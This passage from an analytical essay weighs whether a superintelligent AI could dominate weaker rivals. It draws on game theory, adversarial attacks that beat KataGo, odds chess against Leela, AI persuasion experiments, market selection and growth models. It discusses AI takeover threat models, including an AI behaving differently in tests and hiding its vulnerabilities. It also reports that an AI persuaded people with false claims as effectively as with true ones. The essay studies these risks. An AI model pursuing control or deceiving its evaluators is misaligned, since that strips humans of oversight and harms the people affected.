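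Fortnow and Whang's program learns quickly at matching pennies because it learns something from every loss and the opponent cannot punish experiments. The prisoner's dilemma is different. In their version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose a machine defects until its opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. An opponent who knew the sequence could earn 4 points a round, but without it she earns at most 1. For a machine with 101 states, the sequence is 100 moves long, and Fortnow and Whang show that any search method can take about 2^100 rounds to find it. A player trying to score points would have no reason to use this strategy, since it earns nothing once the opponent succeeds, but the example shows that a simple rival can be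 very hard to exploit fully.

Other machines punish a single move for ever. One might cooperate until its opponent defects once and then never cooperate again. A player who defects early to test such a machine loses the better payoff from continued cooperation. Fortnow and Whang call such strategies "vengeful". They show that a program can eventually do as well as possible against any finite automaton, but only if "as well as possible" allows for the damage done while the program was learning.

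A weak player can get the larger share by being vengeful. Suppose a machine cooperates in four rounds out of every ten, but defects for ever once its opponent defects. The opponent averages 1.2 points a round if she always cooperates, and 1 in the long run if she doesn't. If she knows what the machine will do and can't change it, her best choice is to cooperate every time, and the machine then averages 3.6. Greater intelligence doesn't get her a better deal and only helps her see that she should accept this one. Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet, whose work Fortnow and Whang extend, subtitled their 1989 paper on limited and unlimited players "The tyranny of the weak".

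The machine's threat works because the machine can't reconsider. A person who makes the same threat might give in, and a stronger player might make a binding threat first. When both players have something to lose, many results are therefore possible, and the more capable player doesn't always get the better deal.

Fortnow and Whang also construct a fairly simple opponent that no program can exploit well, even with unlimited computing time. The best possible play against it earns 4 points a round, but no program can keep its long-run average above 2.5. The opponent goes through all possible programs and checks whether each one would have made a particular move that the player made earlier. When it finds a match, it defects for as many rounds as have already been played. It returns to every program again and again, including the one the player is using. By the end of each run of defections,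 the player has earned at most 4 points a round in half the rounds and at most 1 in the other half, an average of no more than 2.5.

### Unpredictability from cryptography

A player without a steady supply of random numbers may need only a short, secret random key. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches such a key, of say 128 bits, into a very long sequence of heads and tails. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, then no efficient program can tell this sequence from real coin tosses, and so none can win noticeably more than half its rounds of matching pennies against a player who uses it, because winning that often would distinguish the sequence from coin tosses.

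This restores much of the protection that the automata lost. A stored list of 128 tosses repeats after 128 rounds, but a generator with a 128-bit key can run for longer than any real match without repeating. To predict the tosses, the stronger player would have to try up to 2^128 keys or find a mathematical weakness in the generator (see "Whether hard combinatorial problems limit the advantage").

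The stronger player wins again if it has no limit on computing time. Fortnow and Whang prove that some program beats every polynomial-time opponent at matching pennies, provided the opponent doesn't use randomness. The program assumes that its opponent is using the first program on a list, and moves to the next one each time it loses a round, until it stops losing. This is the same hypothesis testing as before, but running through the list could take longer than the universe will last.

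Cryptography can also help several weak players against a strong one. Suppose two allies and a leader each choose heads or tails, and the allies win if they both choose the opposite of the leader. Whatever the leader does, the allies win a quarter of the time if they toss separate coins, but half the time if they secretly share one toss.

The allies may have no private way to share the toss. Gossner (1998), in *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, considers players with limited computing power who can communicate only in public. He assumes they have a trapdoor function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse without a secret. They can then keep an opponent's payoff as low as if they had coordinated their random choices in private. In the example, one ally could encrypt a shared key so that only the other could read it, even if the leader also received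 the message.

Concealed coordination helps whichever side can hide it from the other, so stronger players can use it too. In *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, Bavly and Peretz (2019) find that several players may be able to coordinate against another when all of them can recall only a limited number of past rounds.

Encryption may even make it easier to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Earlier work suggested that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game with several players could be impractically slow. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that finding one takes only polynomial time if the players are efficient programs that can store information between rounds and use public-key encryption.

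### From fixed games to real contests

Randomising stops an opponent from gaining by predicting a player's choices, but the result it guarantees may still be bad. A guard who can watch only one of 100 equally tempting doors will stop 1% of break-ins if she chooses at random, and no other method will stop more against a thief who also chooses at random. If the stronger side begins with more money or weapons, the value of the game may already be a crushing defeat for the weaker side.

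The guarantees for learners are also about averages over many rounds. An average shortfall of 0.015 a round hardly matters to a shop that sets prices every day, but it matters a great deal to a country that can't survive a single loss. The 10,000-round learner can fall short by up to 152 points in total, and most of that shortfall could come early, while it is still learning. An even result in each match also doesn't determine which kind of player spreads through a population (see "When an advantage grows into control").

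The size of the game also matters. The minimax theorem applies to chess, so each side has a strategy that guarantees it at least the value of the game, and it needs no randomness. But nobody knows what that strategy is, because chess has more than 10^44 possible positions and a full strategy needs a move for every position that could arise. Multiplicative weights wouldn't help in practice, because if each full strategy counts as one action, the formula above requires more than 10^47 games to get within 0.015 of the value.

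A child can therefore hold a superintelligence to a draw at matching pennies but not at chess. The child can play matching pennies perfectly, but both players fall far short of perfect chess, and the one who comes closer wins. Premise 4 is false for small, known games in which the weaker player can keep a random choice secret. It is much more plausible for contests as complicated as chess or a war, where neither side can work out a safe strategy (see "What contests between unequal players have shown").

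War also differs from chess in that nobody has a complete list of the possible moves. All the theorems in this section assume a fixed set of actions. The coin protects the child only while the opponent can't see how it landed, and an opponent with a hidden camera would win every round. The guard's 3/4 depends on the thief being able to enter only one room a night. If he digs a tunnel to both, he can take 3 or more on nights when she watches the second room, and perhaps every night if he bribes her replacement.

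The multiplicative-weights rule works a little better against surprises, because the player doesn't need a list of the opponent's moves. Whatever the thief does, the player will do almost as well on average as the best single action on her own list. But if that list contains only "watch the first room" and "watch the second room", both may be nearly useless once there is a tunnel. She can't learn to block the tunnel until blocking it is on her list, and a more capable thief may find the next way in before she has thought of it.

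## What contests between unequal players have shown

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. The game has even more possible positions than chess, so nobody can work out a safe strategy for it, and even the best player has weaknesses an opponent might find. The best programs now play far better than any human. If premise 4 of the case for domination were true, and weaker rivals could never defend themselves against a much more capable opponent, a player who loses to amateurs would have no chance against these programs.

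### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches possible continuations before choosing a move.

The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started out playing at random and improved by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

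Their first attacker needed only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting KataGo to end the game while behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is usually above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is already enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined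 ten million positions, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer.

The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. But its trick is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

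### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The old attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then gave their attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against the improved network when that network searched 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developer's method of practising on known rings. A new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when the network searched 4,096 positions a move. At 65,536 positions, the attacker won only 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. After the developer added examples of this attack to KataGo's training, another new attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 positions. The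 researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An attacker that exploited it won 91% of games at 512 positions a move, after 6% as much training as its victim.

For their next defence, Tseng and colleagues had an attacker and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. This made attacks require more computing power but did not stop them. By the end, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to attacks it had already met. But the last attacker, with 26% of the defender's computing power, still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A new attacker that had not taken part in the training won 81% at 512 positions with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, but only 4% at 4,096.

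The researchers also replaced KataGo's neural network design with a vision transformer, to test whether the old design caused the weakness. The new program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to a ring attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two designs and reports that the combination is much better at recognising ladders, another pattern that stretches across the board. According to Tseng and colleagues, a mixed network of this kind resists ring attacks better but is still vulnerable.

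These results show that a player with great average strength can still lose to much weaker ones. But the attackers had an unusual advantage, because their victim never changed while they practised. They could lose any number of games without penalty until they found something that worked. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little effort compared with finding it, and they suggest that a program might do better if it kept learning while its opponents looked for weaknesses. A superintelligence could keep learning in this way, and it might also prevent its rivals from getting a copy to practise on.

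### Cycles and spinning tops

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Mathematicians call this kind of cycle non-transitive, and the gene variants in the opening section form one too.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied how common these cycles are. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, in which height represents strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

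"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each strategy in the proof has a number, which a player signals by the order in which they place stones on their own half of the board. The 180 points there allow more than 2^1000 different orders. Once both players have signalled their numbers, they look them up in a table that lists a winner for every pair, and the listed loser resigns. Any winner can be listed for each pair, so the table can be filled in to make all the strategies form one cycle, each beating the next. Nobody trying to win would play this way, but the proof shows how large a cycle a long game can contain.

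To test the picture, Czarnecki and colleagues collected programs of different strengths for nine games, usually about 1,000 per game, and sorted them into layers. The top layer contained the strategies that an ideal player would mix, the next contained those it would mix if the top layer were unavailable, and so on. The middle layers were the largest, as predicted. Training a new program to beat just one earlier version often cycled through the same strategies without progress, while training it to beat a large enough group usually led to the strongest strategies.

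If cycles become rare near the top, a very strong player should rarely lose to a weak one. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo doesn't fit this expectation. Both findings can be right, because a higher layer does better than a lower one as a whole, but a member of the lower layer may still beat a member of the higher. KataGo may also be far from perfect play, even though it is much stronger than people.

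In some contests, players have to mix more strategies as the level of play rises. Czarnecki and colleagues found this in Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. With six units each and three battlefields, an even split of 2-2-2 loses to 3-3-0, which loses to 4-1-1, which loses to 2-2-2. Choosing where to attack or what to guard partly resembles Blotto, so great skill may help a general less in those choices than it would help a chess player.

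### How much material skill can replace

KataGo and its attackers start each game with equal forces, but in chess at odds the stronger side removes some of its own pieces before the game. Odds games therefore show how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. The best evidence comes from special versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Ordinary engines look for the best move against a perfect opponent, which is of little use in a losing position. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who has written about the odds versions, explains that these versions instead create and maintain tension, even if that means sacrificing a few more pawns. Over one month, the version that starts without a knight scored about 92% in more than 1,100 games against opponents with an average rating of 2389.

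Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, two reports on the engine's website, cover other opponents:

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for each human player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
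| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Usually 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
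| A queen | Nakamura | About a minute | Drew the match |

Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Each side starts with 39 points, so a rook is about 13% of the total. Kaufman, who runs the bots, thinks this count overvalues the rook at the start of a game. Even so, a strong player who starts with an extra rook should easily beat another human.

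How large a handicap Leela can overcome depends heavily on how fast the game is. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the difference between fast and slow games at about 600 rating points when the engine gives up a rook. In slow games, it estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. The world's best players are rated well above both levels, so they would probably win a slow match with either advantage.

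The human winners in Jerusalem simplified the position until their extra material decided the game. This took very accurate play. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with scores of over 90%. In the challenge where Leela swapped its queen for a knight, beating it took more than 70 moves on average. Several grandmasters tried for the prize, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong won more games than he lost. A player who has to find seventy good moves in a few minutes may gain little from an advantage that is decisive in theory.

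The bots' operator supplied most of these figures, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings. But the large number of games makes the pattern convincing. The humans also had to play without an engine's help. The organisers refused to pay the prize to anyone they suspected of using one, because an ordinary chess program with an extra rook would almost certainly beat Leela. So a weaker side with more material and a fairly good adviser is in a much better position than these matches suggest.

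In Go, the gap between top programs and top professionals is smaller than many enthusiasts had assumed. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match between KataGo and the world's strongest professional, who received a handicap of two extra stones and more time. Shin won 2–1, apparently without using a ring attack or anything like it.

Chess handicaps are also small compared with the differences in resources that matter for world domination. When Leela gives up a rook, it loses an eighth of its material, whereas a project with a billion dollars has the equivalent of less than a thousandth of one per cent of the world's annual output. Skill would have to make up for a far larger disadvantage than a missing rook, or the project would first have to grow (see "When an advantage grows into control").

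### Bargaining, where the weaker side can leave

Unlike a chess player in the middle of a game, a trader can switch to someone else. Suppose a seller won't accept less than $60 for a bicycle and a buyer won't pay more than $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. However well the buyer negotiates, he can gain at most $40, and the seller can't end up worse off than if she had kept the bicycle. If another buyer has offered her $90, she can get at least that much without any negotiating skill.

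The stronger bargainer does best when the weaker one has no other offers or doesn't know what the goods are worth. He may also gain from volume, since an extra $5 on each of a million sales comes to $5 million. But a seller who sticks to a sensible minimum price can lose only part of the gain from trade, unlike a weak chess player, who can lose everything. Persuasion is a more dangerous skill than haggling because the minimum price no longer protects the seller if the buyer can change her mind about what the goods are worth.

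### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, put several AI models up against people in 18,978 typed conversations. In three of their four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The table gives the change in agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics:

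| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could have been due to chance, and remained 4.1 points behind the AI. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

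The AI led because it wrote more. It produced 294 words a message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

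In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence a person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation.

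This is strong evidence against the view that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text. It is much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that the machine's rivals will have AI too. The platform disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text, and a debater who could paste it in might well have matched the machine. Persuading someone to give away part of an unexpected pound is also very different from persuading them to act against their own interests, as a guard would by letting a dangerous AI out. All the participants had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, which people outside a paid study can refuse.

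### Forecasting

Professional forecasters again did slightly better than the best bots in a tournament that the forecasting website Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. The 173 bots answered 297 scored questions about coming events. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 for leading bots, with a margin of uncertainty about 8.5 points wide, so their ranking may depend a lot on luck. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots, which fits Hanson's view that improvements spread quickly.

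Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of the website's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring of 2026, in the top 3%. But many people answer only a few questions. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the same bot also came 33rd, which is below the middle. Even winning a single cup would show only that a bot can beat a large field once, because the winner of a large field usually needs luck as well as skill.

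Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extends earlier trends to July 2026 and estimates that the best AIs would score about 31, compared with 36 for top professionals. On that trend, AI would match the professionals in about six months. Some leading human forecasters were already unsure they could beat the bots.

If bots only matched trained people at forecasting, that wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect trained people to be near the limit that chance sets. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off soon after the bots catch up. If the scores keep rising, people had more room for improvement than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Results so far show such room in persuasion but not in forecasting.

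### When the stronger side wins nearly always

The most one-sided results come from long games with no luck, such as chess, where small advantages add up and neither player can calculate a safe strategy. Speed makes the imbalance worse. Strong chess players can make good use of an extra rook when they have hours to think, and debaters are as persuasive as an AI that has to write as slowly as they do. The chess players and debaters also had to compete without AI tools, which added to the imbalance.

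A conflict with a superintelligent AI could have many of these features. It would probably involve a long series of decisions that nobody could calculate in full, and the AI would think faster than people. But luck would also play some part, and people would start with nearly all the resources and probably with other AI systems to advise them. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for people who compete alone and under time pressure, but not for rivals who have good tools, more resources and time to use them.

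An AI's developers might have a copy of it to study, as KataGo's attackers did, and might have more access to its inner workings than those attackers had. But the attackers lost almost every game at first, and losing did them no harm. People looking for a blind spot in an AI that was trying to take control would have to find it in tests, where the AI might behave differently, or during the conflict, when a single defeat could be final.

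## When an advantage grows into control

Unlike in chess, where each game starts with equal forces, the winner in business or war usually keeps what it has won and can use it in the next round. Premise 5 of the case for domination, on which Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage depends, is that a lead compounds in this way until nobody can catch up. That requires the leader to keep growing faster than everyone else for long enough, whatever they do in the meantime.

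### How a faster grower's share rises

Suppose two parties have resources R1 and R2, which grow at steady, continuously compounded rates g1 and g2. After t years:

R1 ÷ R2 = starting ratio × e^((g1 − g2)t)

A party with 1% of all resources starts with 1/99 as much as everyone else combined. If its growth rate is 10 percentage points a year higher than everyone else's, it reaches half of the total when e^(0.1t) = 99, which takes about 46 years. It reaches 99% after another 46 years. Rivals could easily overlook the early part of this rise, because after 23 years the party has only about 9%.

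| Growth advantage (percentage points a year) | Years from 1% to half | Years from 0.001% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 1,151 |
| 10 | 46 | 115 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 11.5 |

The last column roughly describes a project with a billion dollars in today's world economy. Starting with a thousandth of the resources makes the climb only two and a half times as long, whereas cutting the growth advantage to a tenth makes it ten times as long. Even slightly slower growth, which an optimiser might accept in order to respect human values, therefore adds up over time (see "What the results imply for friendly outcomes").

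The rule assumes that neither party affects the other's growth. In practice, several things break it:

- Trade passes on some of the leader's gains. A leader that buys parts from its rivals and sells them better machines helps them to grow too.
- Copying lets followers grow faster as they fall further behind. Suppose each doubling of the leader's technological lead adds 5 percentage points to a follower's growth. A leader that would otherwise grow 10 points faster stops pulling away once its technology is four times as good.
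- Shared bottlenecks hold everyone back. If all AI developers need chips from the same factory, the leader can outgrow the factory only by taking chips from its rivals, and the factory's owner can raise the price.
- Theft and war move resources directly. The party in the example spends decades among rivals with many times its resources, and they could seize its assets. A leader with better weapons could also seize theirs, in much less than 46 years.

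### Markets and accurate beliefs

A more capable optimiser might grow faster just by predicting better. According to the market selection hypothesis, markets gradually transfer wealth to the traders with the most accurate beliefs. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates this with traders who bet repeatedly on which of two events will happen. In each round, all traders save the same share of their wealth and divide those savings between the two events in proportion to how likely they think each one is. The whole pot is then shared among the traders in proportion to how much each bet on the event that happened.

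Suppose the first event happens 60% of the time. One trader knows this, and the other thinks the chance is 50%. Whenever the first event happens, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's rises by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. Whenever the second happens, it falls by a factor of 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is:

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

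This number replaces g1 − g2, so an accurate trader who begins with 1% of the wealth typically has half of it after about 228 rounds. Even if nobody knows the true chance, the wealth goes to the trader whose estimate is closest, provided all save equally.

Saving habits can outweigh accuracy. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = ln β − I

β is the weight a trader gives to the next period relative to the present one, and in this example it equals the share of wealth she saves. The term I measures how inaccurate her beliefs are, and is 0 for the accurate trader and 0.020 for the other. A trader with a lower index than another trader eventually loses almost all her wealth. If the accurate trader saves 95% of her wealth each round and the mistaken one saves 98%, their indices are about −0.051 and −0.040, so the mistaken trader ends up with nearly all the wealth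 and market prices come to reflect her mistake.

Sandroni (2000) showed in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if some traders have correct expectations and all value the future equally, only traders with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* to any economy whose total resources stay within fixed limits and whose markets are complete, meaning people can bet on every possible event. In these economies, willingness to take risks doesn't affect who survives.

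When markets are incomplete, a trader with a mistaken forecast can win out over one whose forecast is correct. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can save only by buying the same asset. The first correctly expects the asset to double his money, and the second wrongly expects it to triple hers. She therefore saves more, and since both get the same return, his share of their combined wealth falls from a half to about 2.5% in nine periods. He would win if he could bet against her forecast, but the market offers no such bet.

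*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) points out that selection can also fail when total consumption grows too quickly. In a fast-growing economy, people who are more willing to postpone consumption save more, and they may outlast people with better beliefs. This exception matters here because those who argue that one optimiser could dominate also predict very fast growth. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) finds that markets with infinitely many traders can favour lucky people with wrong beliefs over skilled ones.

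Having fewer things to learn is another advantage. Among equally patient traders who all eventually discover the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly and lose their wealth to the others. If the slower learner has one extra unknown to estimate, the quicker learner's relative wealth grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. A generalist who considers many theories could therefore lose to a specialist who happened to start with the right few.

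In the betting example, a weaker trader can protect her share of total wealth by taking the market price as her own estimate of the probability. Her share then stays exactly the same in every round, however clever the others are. Index funds rest on a similar idea. But this defence works only for publicly traded investments. If a leader kept its best projects to itself, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool did, its rivals would have no price to copy.

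### Winning every match but not the population

Traders in these models compete only through prices. When two parties deal directly and repeatedly, one may be able to force the other to accept a smaller share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that extort an unfair share of the points when players repeat the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma. This version differs from Fortnow and Whang's only in giving a lone defector 5 points instead of 4.

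One such strategy ensures that, in the long run, the extortioner's average gain above 1 point is three times the opponent's. It needs to remember only the last round:

| Last round | Extortioner's points | Opponent's points | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
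| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These chances work because, over a long match, the extortioner must stop cooperating as often as it starts again. Count its last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected, and subtract this from its chance of cooperating next. The difference must average zero over the match. The strategy makes the difference in every row equal to:

((extortioner's points − 1) − 3 × (opponent's points − 1)) ÷ 26

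After mutual cooperation, for example, the difference is 11/13 − 1 = −4/26, which matches the formula's (2 − 6) ÷ 26. The difference averages zero, so the extortioner's average gain above 1 must be three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

If the opponent always defects, both players get 1 point a round. The opponent can raise its score by cooperating more, but the extortioner's score then rises three times as much. An opponent that adapts step by step ends up cooperating every time, earning about 1.91 points a round while the extortioner earns about 3.73.

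People sometimes give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) describes laboratory matches between people and computer players. When the match was long and people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

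Extortion does much worse when it becomes common. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that two extortioners who meet soon defect for ever, because neither cooperates after a round in which both defected. Suppose a population contains only extortioners and players who always cooperate, everyone meets everyone else equally often, and strategies that earn more points spread:

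| | Points against an extortioner | Points against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 3.73 |
| Cooperator | 1.91 | 3 |

Extortioners do better than cooperators when they are rare and mostly meet cooperators, but worse once they are common and mostly meet each other. The two strategies earn the same when extortioners make up four-ninths of the population, so extortion spreads no further, even though an extortioner beats every cooperator it meets.

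Adami and Hintze also tested a related strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points a round. They matched it against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Pavlov loses when the two meet, scoring 2 points a round to its opponent's 2.45 or so. But two Pavlov players earn 3 points each, while two players using the other strategy earn only 2 each. In the equations, Pavlov drove its rival to extinction from every starting mix, and it also took over in simulations of 1,024 players.

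Extortioners could avoid this problem by recognising one another and cooperating. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be brief, because opponents would evolve to counteract it, for example by imitating the recognition signal. Copies of an AI might keep the advantage longer, since they could identify themselves with a secret cryptographic key that rivals would find hard to forge.

A single optimiser that doesn't need to spread copies of itself wouldn't face the problem. One extortioner among many cooperators scores 3.73 points a round, while they score about 3 with one another, so it slowly accumulates more points than any of them. Their best response would be to deal only with one another.

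### One leader and many comparable rivals

How much a leader gains may depend on whether its rivals act together. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers an economy in which AI can do all the work. Such an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth may speed up as it gets larger. If the growth rate is proportional to output, Y, then:

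Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the initial output and k is a constant. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can hold only for a limited time.

Suppose a leader with an output of 11 faces nine rivals with outputs of 10 each, and nobody trades. The leader produces about 11% of the total. When its output has grown tenfold, it produces twice as much as each rival and 18% of the total. When its output has grown a hundredfold, it produces 11 times as much as each rival and 55% of the total.

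Now suppose the nine rivals trade freely with one another and grow as a single economy with an output of 90. By the time this bloc has grown tenfold, the leader has grown by only 12%, and its share has fallen to about 1.4%.

Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country had the same AI technology, the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow the United States. A country could outgrow such a bloc only if it started with more than half of the world's output.

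Leading in AI might bring a country to that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar increase relative to other countries would give the United States about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

### What stops rivals from combining

A coalition can have enough resources to contain a leader and still fall apart. Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's resources and ten rivals have 6% each. Together the rivals have 60%, but if the leader wins over any two of them, its side has 52%. The first to change sides may get good terms, while those who hold out risk ending up on the losing side. Each rival would also prefer that the others make the sacrifices containment requires, such as refusing the leader's cheap goods.

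The leader's partners also have a reason to hesitate, because they face the same danger as Bostrom's conspirators. Forethought notes that if a bloc with 51% of the economy outgrew everyone else, a majority within the bloc could later outgrow the other members in the same way. People who foresee this may refuse to join.

Forethought doubts that this fear would always hold a bloc back, because the bloc's members might share an ideology or use AI to make promises they can't break. The risk is smaller for a single country, whose government can stop regions from breaking away, and would be smaller still for an AI whose copies all keep the same goals.

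*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), argues that rivals need only enough power to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to build than enough to dominate it. That is plausible for encryption, where defence takes little effort, but less so for weapons that are hard to stop. Wu also suggests that a leader might be unable to disable competitors it doesn't know about. Secrecy can equally protect a leader, since rivals can't combine against a project they haven't noticed.

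Resources also add up more easily than skill. Ten countries can pool their steel, soldiers and money, but a thousand amateur chess players voting on each move would still lose to Stockfish. A coalition's larger resources therefore help most when its members also have AI systems nearly as capable as the leader's. Omohundro's plan for machines that police one another assumes that they do.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

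Even a country that produced more than half of the world's output would depend on others. For example, chip factories need machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace those machines. Forethought suggests that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but the leader would keep its share and could then outgrow the rest. The leader might also threaten to stop trading to get a deal that let it pull ahead without this loss.

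Forethought finds copying a stronger objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century, partly by adopting existing technology. When developers sell access to an AI, rivals can try to train their own systems on its answers, and anyone who gets hold of a new robot can take it apart.

Competition within the leading country would spread technology further. An American company might sell AI advice to German factories, which already have workers and machines and would then build the new robots themselves. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer.

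Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. That effort might come from a group that had seized power, or from an alliance of countries that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

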